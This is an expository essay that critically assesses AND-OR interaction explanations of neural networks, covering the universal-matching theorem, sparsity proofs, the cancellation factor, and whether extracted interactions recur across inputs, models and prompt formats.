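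The theorem therefore does not help in choosing a split. With three words, there are 15 unknowns (seven AND effects, seven OR effects and a constant) but only eight outputs. Chen and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a formula for five on-off variables, written as a sum of three AND terms and one OR term. Four effects explain the formula exactly if the split follows its terms, and six explain it exactly if only AND effects are used.

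The usual remedy is to look for the split with the smallest effects. For each masked input T, the AND part is ½v(T) + γ(T) and the OR part is ½v(T) − γ(T), where γ(T) is an adjustable number. An optimizer then chooses all the γ values to minimize

Σ |I(S)| + |J(S)|

over all nonempty sets S. This sum of absolute values, known as an L1 objective, favors a small number of effects, as the lasso does in LIME. For the rule about "boring", "dull" and "awful", the seven AND effects have a total size of 14 and the single OR effect has a size of 2, so the optimizer chooses the OR effect.

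Often, however, several splits have the same total. Here are three exact explanations of "not very good":

| Effect | AND only | OR only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| "very" | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| "good" | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" AND "good" | −4 | – | −1 |
| "very" AND "good" | +1 | – | +1 |
| "not" OR "good" | – | +4 | +3 |
| "very" OR "good" | – | −1 | – |
| Total absolute size | 9 | 11 | 9 |

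The AND-only and mixed explanations both have four effects and a total of 9, the lowest possible for any split of these outputs. A reader of the AND-only explanation would conclude that "good" is a strong positive word that "not" reverses, but in the mixed explanation "good" has no effect of its own. Both explanations predict every output correctly, so comparing them with the network's outputs cannot show which is right.

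Chen and colleagues use Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually the best, to justify searching for few effects. But on BERT, a language model, they found that two searches on the same sentence from different starting values shared only 21% of their strongest interactions. They attribute this to separate minima with similar totals. However, the objective is convex, so all its minima have the same total. If both searches converged, they must have found different solutions with equal totals, like the tie in the table.

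Noise in the network's outputs can also distort interactions. An interaction among ten variables is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so an error of only 0.01 in each output could change it by more than 10. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the optimizer subtract a small noise term from each output. The term can be at most 2% of the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the fully masked input. Li and Zhang had suggested a limit of 5% in their 2023 note on AND-OR interactions. With either limit, the match is no longer exact, but the error is bounded for each masked input separately, which a high R² does not guarantee.

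### An exact match for any table

The proof of universal matching requires only one number for each subset of the variables and uses no facts about neural networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the transform for any real-valued function of n on-off variables. For example, we could fill the eight rows of the running example with the first eight digits of π: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The constant is then 3, and the interactions are −2 for N, 1 for V, −2 for G, 3 for NV, 10 for NG, 0 for VG and −7 for NVG. They reproduce the digits exactly, but the 10 for NG is not evidence of an association between "not" and "good", because the digits are unrelated to the words.

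The transform turns 2^n outputs into 2^n effects and neither loses nor adds information, so the match would be exact for a well-trained network, an untrained one or a list of random numbers. This is the main objection to treating universal matching as a discovery about networks.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". Ren and colleagues describe the Harsanyi dividend as the unique faithful metric, and they require a faithful metric's effects to add up to the output on every masked input. By that standard, the interactions computed from π are faithful too. They describe their table correctly, just as the interaction of −4 correctly describes how the network scores "not" and "good" together and apart. Under the objection, such descriptions are still correct, but an exact match does not justify concluding that the network reasons with these interactions.

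In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) warned that the interactions in their own group's work might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaningful concept behind them. They proposed three tests that arbitrary numbers would be unlikely to pass. The tests were that a few interactions should account for most of the output, that the same interactions should recur in other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and that each interaction should consistently push the output toward a particular class.

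Li and Zhang tested networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional point clouds, and typically found 20 to 80 strong interactions per input. They also examined extreme cases in which a network collapsed into a nearly linear model or failed to learn interactions that transfer. These failures show that the tests can have a negative result. Li and Zhang acknowledged that they had no theoretical proof that transferable concepts emerge.

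If a table's outputs are independent random numbers from a continuous distribution, an exact AND-OR explanation is almost certainly not sparse, because it needs 2^n numbers, as many as the table itself. The variance of an AND interaction among k variables is also 2^k times the variance of a single output, so an interaction among ten variables would typically be 32 times as large as the standard deviation of the outputs.

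By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that a small share of the interactions could closely approximate trained networks. They extracted interactions from image classifiers, language models and a point-cloud network, using nine or ten variables per input. They kept only the 100 strongest effects out of about 2,000 (about 1,000 for the point clouds), added a constant to correct the average error, and still obtained an R² of 0.997 over the masked inputs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that few strong interactions suffice if the network responds to masking in certain regular ways. The compression that Zhang and colleagues found is evidence about networks that universal matching could not provide. But 100 effects is still a long explanation for a reader, given that a ten-word input has only 1,024 masked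 copies.

Transfer between networks is less direct evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues consider interactions that several networks share more faithful than those found in only one. But transfer is better evidence that an interaction reflects the task than that it describes a particular network. A network may rely on an accident of its own training that no other network shares. A faithful explanation of that network has to include the accident, which an auditor may care about more than anything else.

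### A chosen vocabulary

The researchers who developed the method disagree on how much it reveals. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* treats interactions as the detailed patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe the method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of interactions. They accept that other representations are possible and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

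The cautious version is easier to defend because the number of interactions depends on the space as well as on the network. Suppose a network returns 1 when an even number of words is present and 0 otherwise. One sentence describes its behavior completely, but its AND explanation for three words consists of a constant of 1, an effect of −1 for each word, +2 for each pair and −4 for all three. For n words, all 2^n − 1 effects are nonzero, and their magnitudes grow with their order. A short list of interactions therefore shows only that ANDs suit the network's outputs, since a simple function that they suit badly can need a long list.

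### Interactions compared with fitted surrogates

Li and colleagues also call the AND-OR model a surrogate, as do Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*. If a least-squares surrogate includes every product of variables and is fitted to every masked input, its coefficients are exactly the Harsanyi interactions, because no other coefficients bring the error to zero.

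In practice they differ in the following ways:

| | Fitted surrogate, such as LIME | AND-OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | A weighted sample of altered copies | All 2^n masked copies |
| How coefficients are obtained | Weighted least squares on the sample | Signed sums of outputs, after an optimizer chooses the AND-OR split |
| Size | The user's choice, often five to ten terms | Up to about 2^(n+1) effects, typically 50 to 150 strong ones |
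| Cost | One network run per sample, for example 5,000 | 2^n network runs, plus the search for a split |
| Error | No limit in advance, but measurable on fresh samples | Zero or within a set tolerance, with no such limit once weak effects are dropped |

Ren and colleagues criticize simpler models that imitate a network because researchers usually judge them only by how well they fit its output. The same criticism applies to interactions, since universal matching is also a statement about fit. However, interactions fit the network's output on every masked copy of the input, so no unsampled copy can be an exception. This advantage weakens when researchers shorten the explanation, because even if each effect they drop is small, the omissions can add up to a large error on some masked copies.

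For short inputs, the exact method can require fewer network runs than LIME. Ten variables require 1,024 runs, about a fifth of the 5,000 samples used in some LIME experiments, but 13 variables require 8,192. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that the computation needed to extract interactions grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for Shapley values.

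Researchers often reduce computation by treating only part of the input as variables, which narrows the guarantee. For some of their image classifiers, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer's feature map, a grid of intermediate values that preserves the layout of the image, into 25 blocks. They used the ten blocks with the strongest average activation as variables and never masked the other 15. The explanation therefore covers 1,024 of the grid's roughly 33.6 million masked versions.

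## Why would a small number of interactions be enough?

Interactions can match any table of outputs exactly, so we would learn more about a network if its outputs needed only a few of them. A reader who needs all 1,024 AND effects for ten variables might as well read the 1,024 outputs. If 50 effects reproduce the outputs almost as accurately, the explanation is a real simplification, and there is some reason to think that ANDs and ORs suit the way the network combines its inputs.

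The Shanghai Jiao Tong University group that developed the method has therefore tried to prove that trained networks have few salient interactions, meaning those whose effects exceed a chosen threshold. It has published two versions of the argument.

### The 2024 proof

Ren and colleagues presented the earlier version, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, at a machine-learning conference in 2024. It covers only AND interactions. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked inputs that keep exactly m variables, minus the output for the fully masked input. The proof assumes that, for the input being explained:

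1. Interactions above some maximum order have no effect.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases (monotonicity).
3. ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m, for some positive constant p.

The last condition limits how fast the average output can fall as more variables are masked. If p is 1, masked inputs that keep half the variables must retain at least half the rise on average, and if p is 2, at least a quarter. Ren and colleagues argue that these conditions are natural. An effect that needs 100 variables at once would vanish if any one of them were masked, so they regard it as a sign of overfitting. They also expect a well-trained classifier to recognize partly hidden objects and to become more confident as more of each object is visible.

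The proof adds up all the effects of order k, with their signs, to get a total A(k). An interaction of order k is active in a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the masked inputs that keep m variables, so

ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m, k)/C(n, k)

where the sum runs over the orders k. In "not very good", the single-word effects add up to 2 and the pair effects to −3. Two-word copies contain each word two times in three and each pair one time in three, so their average score should be 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. The three scores are −1, −2 and 4, and their average is indeed 1/3.

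Monotonicity keeps every average at or above zero, and the limit on the decline keeps it at or below n^p · ū(1). The averages determine the totals A(k), so these bounds constrain the totals too. Ren and colleagues conclude that each total grows roughly like n^(p+δ), where δ depends on the network and the proof gives no fixed limit for it.

### The cancellation factor

A small total does not imply few interactions, because large positive and negative effects can cancel. The proof handles this with a factor η(k), which is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. It equals 1 or −1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. The number of order-k interactions with an absolute effect of at least τ is then at most

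|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

For the pairs in "not very good", the total is −3 and the absolute effects add up to 5, so η is −0.6. With a threshold of 1, the bound is 3/0.6 = 5. There are only three pairs, and two of them reach the threshold.

Dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives back the sum of the absolute effects. The bound therefore holds for any list of numbers. For example, if their absolute values add up to 5, at most five of those values can be 1 or larger. The theorem's only information about networks comes from its limit on A(k) and the value of η, and Ren and colleagues do not derive that value. They acknowledge that their bound becomes much weaker when positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

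In their experiments, Ren and colleagues set the maximum order at nine, which rules out only one of the 1,023 possible interactions among ten variables. The limit on order therefore does little to explain why a small number of interactions was enough. A limit of three could have explained much more, since it would have left only 175 interactions.

### How the 2024 proof fared on language models

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each sentence they chose ten meaningful words as variables and left the other words in place. They counted an AND effect as salient if it was more than 5% as large as the strongest one.

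| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average salient effects, monotonic sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average salient effects, other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average salient effects in the comparison with the bound | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average upper bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The estimated values of p were about 0.9 to 1.5. The last two rows of the table don't test the three assumptions, because the number of salient effects could not have exceeded the bound even if the assumptions were false. The difference between monotonic and other sentences is better evidence. Sentences that violated monotonicity had 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient effects, so the condition seems related to sparsity. It isn't necessary for sparsity, though, since even those sentences had far fewer than 1,024 salient effects.

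"Not very good" also violates monotonicity, although four effects still explain every output. The average score for "negative", the network's actual verdict, falls from 0 with no words to −0.67 with one, then rises to −0.33 with two and 1 with all three.

The table's percentages come from a filtered set of sentences. Ren and colleagues discarded any sentence for which the model predicted an uninformative word such as "the", or for which restoring all ten words raised the log odds of the predicted word by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. Monotonicity is probably less common in unfiltered text, because a sentence whose score barely rises overall seems more likely to have a dip as words are restored. Ren and colleagues also let an optimizer subtract a small noise term from each output to make the interactions sparser before counting them.

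Later papers from the group restate the theorem as a bound proportional to n^p/τ, leaving out η. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, put p at 0.9 to 1.2 based on experiments. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, put it at 1.9 to 2.2. For ten variables, n^p is 8 to 16 with the lower range and 79 to 158 with the higher one. The two papers therefore differ widely on how fast the number of interactions should grow with the number of input variables.

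The proof is also limited to AND effects. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* extends the sparsity result to OR effects by arguing that an OR is an AND with the masked and unmasked states swapped. But *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that nobody had proved sparsity for explanations that combine AND and OR effects, which the group usually uses. Several 2026 papers, including *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* and the pruning study by Li and colleagues, still cite the three original conditions.

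### The August 2026 version

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on order and cover AND and OR effects together. They scale the outputs so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the original input scores just under 1. Let v̄(k) be the average output over all masked inputs that keep k variables. They require monotonicity, as before, and smoothness:

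|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

Here C is a constant. With ten variables and C = 1, for example, the average gain from one more variable can change by at most 0.1 from one step to the next. The bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(ηε)

where ε is both the threshold for a salient effect and the error that the explanation may make on any masked input. To obtain M, one adds up the AND effects of each order, does the same for the OR effects, and finds the smallest possible sum of the absolute totals that reproduces all the averages v̄(k) to within ε. The cancellation factor η is now the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of all the absolute effects, so it lies between 0 and 1.

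A given sequence of averages determines M. To see how large M typically is, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sequences that meet both criteria for each combination of n, C and ε, and reported the 95th percentile of M. One sampled sequence in twenty has a larger M than the reported value, and sequences drawn uniformly at random may not resemble those of real networks.

They measured η instead of deriving it. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, and it exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of the language inputs and 86.9% of the images. At ε = 0.02, the tolerance in their experiments, the bound is about 133M when η is 0.376. If the score rises from 0 to nearly 1, M must be at least about 0.98, so the bound is at least about 130 for that η and at least about 490 for an η of 0.1.

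The formula also may not strictly bound the explanations that researchers extract. The argument gives a strict bound only if an explanation's order totals attain the minimum M, but the optimizer minimizes the individual effects, which doesn't necessarily minimize the totals.

### Why so much depends on η

Monotonicity and smoothness restrict only the averages. With ten variables there are 11 averages but 1,024 outputs, so very different sets of outputs can have the same averages.

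Suppose a network's average output rises in ten equal steps from 0 to 1. Adding random numbers to the individual outputs leaves these averages unchanged if the numbers sum to zero among all masked inputs that keep the same number of variables. Both criteria therefore still hold, and M does not change. But the random numbers affect nearly every interaction, and if they are much larger than the threshold, most interactions become salient. Only η reflects the difference, because it falls as more effects cancel.

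The two criteria therefore cannot guarantee sparsity without an assumption about η. No theorem in these papers shows why η should stay well above zero or how it changes as the number of input variables grows. Zhang and colleagues measured η on inputs with about ten variables, and it could be much smaller for inputs with a hundred.

Li and colleagues (2026) pruned parameters from two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, and found that mild pruning mainly removed interactions of order four or higher. About half of the removed high-order effects were positive and half were negative, so they largely canceled. This gives some reason for concern about complex interactions, because a bound that divides by η is weakest where effects cancel. However, the pruned networks remained almost as accurate, which suggests that the lost interactions mattered little for the task.

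### What the experiments found

The experimental evidence for sparsity is stronger than the theorems. Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a range of language models on 100 sentences, and a point-cloud network on 100 point clouds of motorbikes. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, out of 1,000 to 2,000 possible interactions. The average varied little with model size, even though the language models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

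The method searches for the smallest total effect that matches every output to within the tolerance, which favors sparse explanations. The result is still informative, because no search can find a short exact explanation if none exists. The count also depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues used 2% of the average change in output between the fully masked and original inputs, while the 2024 proof used 5% of the strongest effect, so their counts are not directly comparable.

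Even when only a few effects are salient, dropping the rest can cause a large error. For example, 1,900 weak effects of the same sign, each just below a threshold of 0.02, could together change the output by almost 38, on a scale where the original input scores about 1. Ren and colleagues argue that most effects below the threshold are exactly zero. Yet they also report that the strengths of these effects fall off roughly exponentially, which suggests that many are small but not zero.

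Zhang and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.997 (give or take 0.002 between models) with the 100 strongest effects, which implies a typical error of about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs. However, they summed the errors over all inputs before calculating R², so inputs whose outputs vary widely count for more. R² could therefore be high despite a poor fit on an input whose outputs vary little, and it does not limit the worst error.

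With ten variables, 100 effects replace 1,024 outputs, a compression of about ten to one. Each effect also needs a label identifying it among about 2,000 possible terms. The point clouds have nine variables and 512 outputs, so the compression is about five to one. An R² for the ten strongest effects would be more informative about explanations people might use, but the main text does not report one.

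To judge whether 0.997 is impressive, we need to know what other tables and other formulas would score. A Walsh expansion is another exact way to write such a table as 1,024 coefficients. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the 100 largest terms of their Walsh expansion would give an R² of only about 0.43. These terms are not ANDs and ORs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that keeping 100 terms does not automatically give a high score. A more demanding comparison would be a least-squares fit with only the ten single variables and their 45 pairs. If that fit came close to 0.997, the high score would be mostly due to the networks' simplicity on these inputs and not to the AND-OR form. Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison in their main text.

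In a test with a different method, models built from a few interactions kept most of the networks' accuracy, but not all of it. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a network on each of two medical datasets, detected its most important interactions, and built an additive model from those interactions alone. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on diabetes data and from 86.9% to 83.6% on heart-disease data. The experiment measured accuracy on the task, so it is only indirect evidence about how well interactions reproduce a network's outputs.

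### The missing test on untrained networks

Zhang and colleagues describe sparsity as an organizing principle of the logic that networks learn. If so, an untrained network should need many more interactions than a trained one. None of the group's papers discussed here reports the number of salient interactions or the R² of the 100 strongest effects for untrained networks or random functions.

The closest evidence comes from studies of training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the total strength of the salient interactions of each order before and during training. In networks with random initial parameters, most of the strength was in medium orders. Early training weakened the medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened the low-order ones, and later training gradually added higher-order interactions again. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in image, language and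 point-cloud networks. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes training as gradually removing noise interactions caused by the random initial parameters.

These results show that training changes which interactions a network has, but they do not show that it makes them sparse. Medium orders contain the most sets (ten variables form 252 sets of order five but only ten of order one), so their total strength can be large even if each effect is modest. To explain the initial pattern, Zhang, Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes, but does not establish, that all the interactions in an untrained network are Gaussian noise of equal variance. Under that assumption, an untrained network would be far from sparse.

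Neural networks seem to favor simple functions even before training. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a randomly initialized perceptron, a very simple network, is much more likely to compute a simple function of on-off inputs than a complex one. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports a similar bias in untrained transformers, the architecture behind most language models. These transformers favor functions whose output seldom changes when one input flips. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that common architectures have some bias toward simple functions even without gradient descent, the usual training method.

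Some of the sparsity might therefore be present before a network has learned anything, although Ren and colleagues attribute it to the task rather than the architecture. Running the same extraction on the same networks before and after training would test this directly. The result would affect the claim that sparse interactions are a sign of learned concepts, but not faithfulness, since a sparse explanation of an untrained network would still describe its outputs correctly.

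### When sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues list several kinds of network output that do not have sparse AND interactions:

| Output | Why there are many interactions | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in each output | An interaction of order k combines 2^k noisy outputs, so the noise does not cancel | Limit on order |
| Parity, such as +1 for an odd number of variables kept and −1 for an even number | Every added variable reverses the output | Monotonicity |
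| A wide OR, such as "at least one patch is blue sky" | An OR of k variables needs 2^k − 1 AND effects | Limit on order |
| A periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs | The output repeatedly rises and falls | Limit on order and monotonicity |

Subtracting a small noise term helps with noise, and allowing OR effects helps with wide ORs. Parity and periodic functions are harder because a few ANDs and ORs cannot capture how their outputs change with each variable.

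Ren and colleagues tested parity by training a small network to judge whether ten binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training examples. The estimated values of p ranged from about 9.9 to 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. With ten variables and p = 10, the factor n^p is ten billion, so a bound of this kind is uninformative for a table with only 1,024 entries.

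Ren and colleagues think parity is not typical of real classification tasks. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) offers some support, since it describes how neural networks generally have difficulty learning parities of many variables. Networks may therefore rarely compute the functions that interactions explain worst. But the small network did learn its training examples, and an auditor cannot assume without checking that a network does not compute such functions.

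### Checking a short input directly

For an input with ten variables, an auditor can check sparsity directly, without a theorem. They can run the network on all 1,024 masked copies, extract the interactions, keep the strongest ones and compare the shortened explanation with the network's output on every copy. The largest error they find is a guaranteed bound for all of these copies, even if the network violates every assumption in both proofs. If no short list gives a small enough error, the network's outputs on this input are not sparse in ANDs and ORs.

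The theorems would be more valuable if they made computing every interaction unnecessary. Ren and colleagues suggest estimating the averages ū(m) from a sample of masked inputs, which takes much less computation than running the network on all of them. This is enough to test monotonicity and estimate p, but not to find η. The published measurements of η required all the interactions, and anyone who has those can count the salient ones directly.

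The time needed for a direct check grows quickly with the number of variables. At 1,000 network runs per second, checking ten variables takes about one second, twenty takes 17 minutes and thirty takes 12 days.

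## Do extracted interactions hold across inputs and models?

A direct check can show that a short list of interactions reproduces every output for one input, but not whether those interactions matter anywhere else. The first eight digits of π gave "not" and "good" an interaction of 10. The next eight digits (5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9 and 3) gave the same pair an interaction of 1, which is unsurprising because the digits have nothing to do with the words. An interaction that recurs in other inputs, and in other networks trained for the same task, is less likely to be an artifact of the fit. Li and Zhang based their 2023 tests on this argument, and most later studies follow their design.

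### What recurrence can rule out

Two unrelated tables of outputs are unlikely to share many interactions with the same signs and similar sizes, so recurrence is good evidence against pure noise. But tables can resemble each other for reasons other than a pattern the networks learned from the task.

The masking method may be one reason interactions recur across texts and networks. Suppose every network lowers its score by 1 whenever any word in a text is masked. The AND explanation of any text then includes an effect of +1 for all its words together, because only the complete text has no masked words. This effect recurs in every text and every network but is unrelated to what the words mean.

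Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same mistake. For example, several networks trained on the snowy wolf photographs might all respond to snow. That effect would describe each network correctly, but finding it in all of them would provide little evidence about wolves.

If two networks return nearly the same outputs on all masked copies of a text, any fixed formula that turns outputs into coefficients will give them similar coefficients. Their Walsh expansions would be similar too, so recurrence is not a reason to prefer ANDs and ORs over other ways of describing a network.

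### Recurrence across inputs

Li and Zhang tested transfer between inputs by compiling a dictionary of the interactions that were most often salient within a class, such as motorbikes. They measured what share of each input's salient interactions the dictionary contained. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually contained more than 60% to 80% of them.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026. They tested a ResNet-50 image classifier on 50 photographs of people with glasses, which it had learned to recognize, and a network called PointNet on 100 point clouds of motorbikes. They divided each face and each motorbike into nine parts, such as the nose and left eye or the seat and front wheel. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in the faces and 68.7% of those in the motorbikes.

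Nine variables allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover only about 10%. This baseline is easy to beat because a dictionary of 100 has room for all 81 interactions that involve one or two variables (nine single-variable effects, 36 pairwise ANDs and 36 pairwise ORs). If most salient interactions are of this kind, high coverage could mean only that the effects are simple, not that particular combinations recur. A random dictionary with the same mix of orders would be a fairer comparison, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

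Coverage also doesn't measure the direction of an effect. An interaction that raises the score for one face and lowers it for another would still count as recurring. Li and Zhang separately measured how often a salient interaction had its more common sign across inputs of one class. The lowest possible value is 0.5, and the average was usually above 0.8.

Li and Zhang's most informative experiments are the ones in which transfer failed. They gave some training examples random labels, then trained small networks to infer indoor position from wireless signal strength. As the share of random labels rose, a dictionary of a given size covered fewer of the interactions, and the interactions' signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. Because the extraction method was the same throughout, at least part of the recurrence they found with clean data depends on what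 the network learned rather than on the method.

### Recurrence across networks

Li and Zhang also trained pairs of networks for the same task, some with the same architecture and some with different ones. They measured what share of one network's salient interactions was also salient in the other. The share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they restricted the first network's list to stronger interactions. For random lists of the same length, it was usually below 0.05.

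An explanation may change between runs even when the network and the input stay the same. When Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on BERT, the two runs shared few of their 100 strongest AND effects and few of their 100 strongest OR effects.

| Model | Overlap of AND effects | Overlap of OR effects |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

With ten variables, two random lists of 100 sets would overlap by about 10%, so the lowest figure is barely better than chance. These numbers may exaggerate the problem, because a list of 100 probably includes many weak effects whose ranking is almost arbitrary. But in one example even the five strongest interactions differed between the two runs.

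Starting every search from the same values would make the result repeatable, but no more likely to be right.

### Searching for shared interactions

Chen and colleagues propose to extract interactions from several networks at once and to favor those that the networks share. For two networks, they minimize

Σ max(|I₁(S)|, |I₂(S)|) + α Σ (|I₁(S)| + |I₂(S)|)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the effects in the two networks, the sums run over all AND and OR effects, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The first term counts only the larger of the two effects for each set, so once one network has a strong effect, the other can have an equally strong effect for the same set without increasing the term. The second term discourages long lists of redundant effects. Chen and colleagues also assume that well-trained networks divide their outputs between AND and OR in similar ways, so they limit how far each network's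 split can differ from a common split.

For one sentence, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under this method, compared with 16 when each network had its own search.

Under this method, finding shared interactions is weaker evidence, because the search now prefers them whenever the outputs allow them. For example, two of the exact explanations for "not very good" had a total size of 9. The AND-only version gave "good" an effect of +3, while the mixed version gave "good" no effect of its own and gave "not" OR "good" an effect of +3. Suppose we search jointly with a second network that adds 3 to the score whenever "not" or "good" is present, or with one that adds 3 only when "good" is present.

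| Explanation of the first network | Total alone | First term, with the "not" OR "good" network | First term, with the "good" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Mixed | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The second term is the same in all four pairings, so the joint search selects the mixed explanation with one partner and the AND-only explanation with the other. The first network is the same in both cases, so an explanation that depends on the researcher's choice of partner is hard to regard as a description of the first network alone.

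Of the two BERT results, the 16 shared interactions from separate searches are therefore the better evidence of similarity. Two random lists of 50 would share only one or two. The gain from 16 to 25 shows that the outputs permit more sharing, but it doesn't show that the networks arrived at it independently. Chen and colleagues also found that raising α from 0 to 1 reduced sharing, so the result depends partly on that setting. A third network that played no part in the search would provide a cleaner test of the selected interactions.

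### Shared interactions in language models

Zhang and colleagues used this joint method to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained, and Phi-4 with a similarly retrained Qwen model. In both comparisons, the proportion of effects that the two models shared was highest for single words and pairs of words. The search itself may have produced some of this agreement.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, from June 2026, avoids that problem by extracting each model's interactions separately. It compares 16 open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each prompt and pair of models, the researchers chose ten words as variables and explained the score of a next word that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

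The models shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prediction, while 58 to 78 were specific to one model. The study gives no chance baseline, but these counts suggest lists of about 80 interactions out of 2,046 possible ones. Two random lists of that length would have about three interactions in common, and the signs would agree for one or two of them. An overlap of 2 is therefore close to chance, while 22 is far above it.

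The shared interactions were stronger on average, and among the newer models they accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. But this percentage compares net effects, so unshared effects that cancel each other hardly count. For example, if the shared effects add up to 2 and the unshared effects are +6 and −5, the shared part is 67% of the score but only 15% of the total strength of the effects. Although the researchers regard the canceling effects as noise, each one changes the output on some masked copies, so an explanation that omits them would be wrong on those copies.

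Older models such as BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B were less similar to the others. The researchers interpret this as evidence that more advanced models converge on common patterns. But BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill gaps in text rather than continue it, so predicting the next word may have been an unfamiliar task for them. Because the researchers explained only words that were likely under both models, the results may also overstate how similar the models are when their predictions differ.

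### Why simple interactions recur more often

Low-order interactions recur more often than high-order ones in nearly all these studies. Zhang and colleagues sought to connect this with generalization (how well a network handles new data). They split a collection of small photographs in half, trained a VGG-16 image classifier on each half, and measured how much of the first network's interaction strength the second network shared. The share was over 70% for single variables but 32.75% for interactions of order six. It was higher for positive effects (42.7%) than for negative ones (31.6%).

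*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* uses a different measure, comparing the average strength of each interaction in training inputs and in new inputs. Low-order interactions again match better, and the ones that fail to generalize are mostly of medium order. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren and colleagues found that the higher-order interactions learned late in training first appear at about the time a network's error on new data begins to diverge from its error on the training data. This divergence is the usual sign of overfitting.

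High-order effects may match less well between two networks partly because differences between the networks' outputs build up in these effects, just as noise does. If the differences are independent and equally large on every masked input, the gap between the networks' effects is typically 5.7 times as large at order six as at order one. A study would have to correct for this to show that simple patterns really generalize better.

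### Small changes to a prompt

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tests whether interactions recur within a single model. The researchers gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks, presenting each question in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The variables were the words of the question and its answer options.

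When a new format changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, as expected by chance. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions changed sign or changed size by more than a factor of two.

The instability score ranges from 0 to 2, where 0 means identical effects and 2 means that every effect reverses its sign. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. For two effects with the same sign, a score of 1.27 means that one is more than four times as large as the other. Stability was higher in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. Most of the improvement came from low-order interactions.

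The study attributes the instability to the models, but the extraction method could cause much of it. The researchers searched for AND and OR effects separately for each format, and Chen and colleagues had shown that two such searches can disagree on the same input. Extracting interactions twice from the same prompt would show how much of the score comes from the search, but the main text does not report this control. This problem affects the comparisons between models less, because all the models went through the same procedure.

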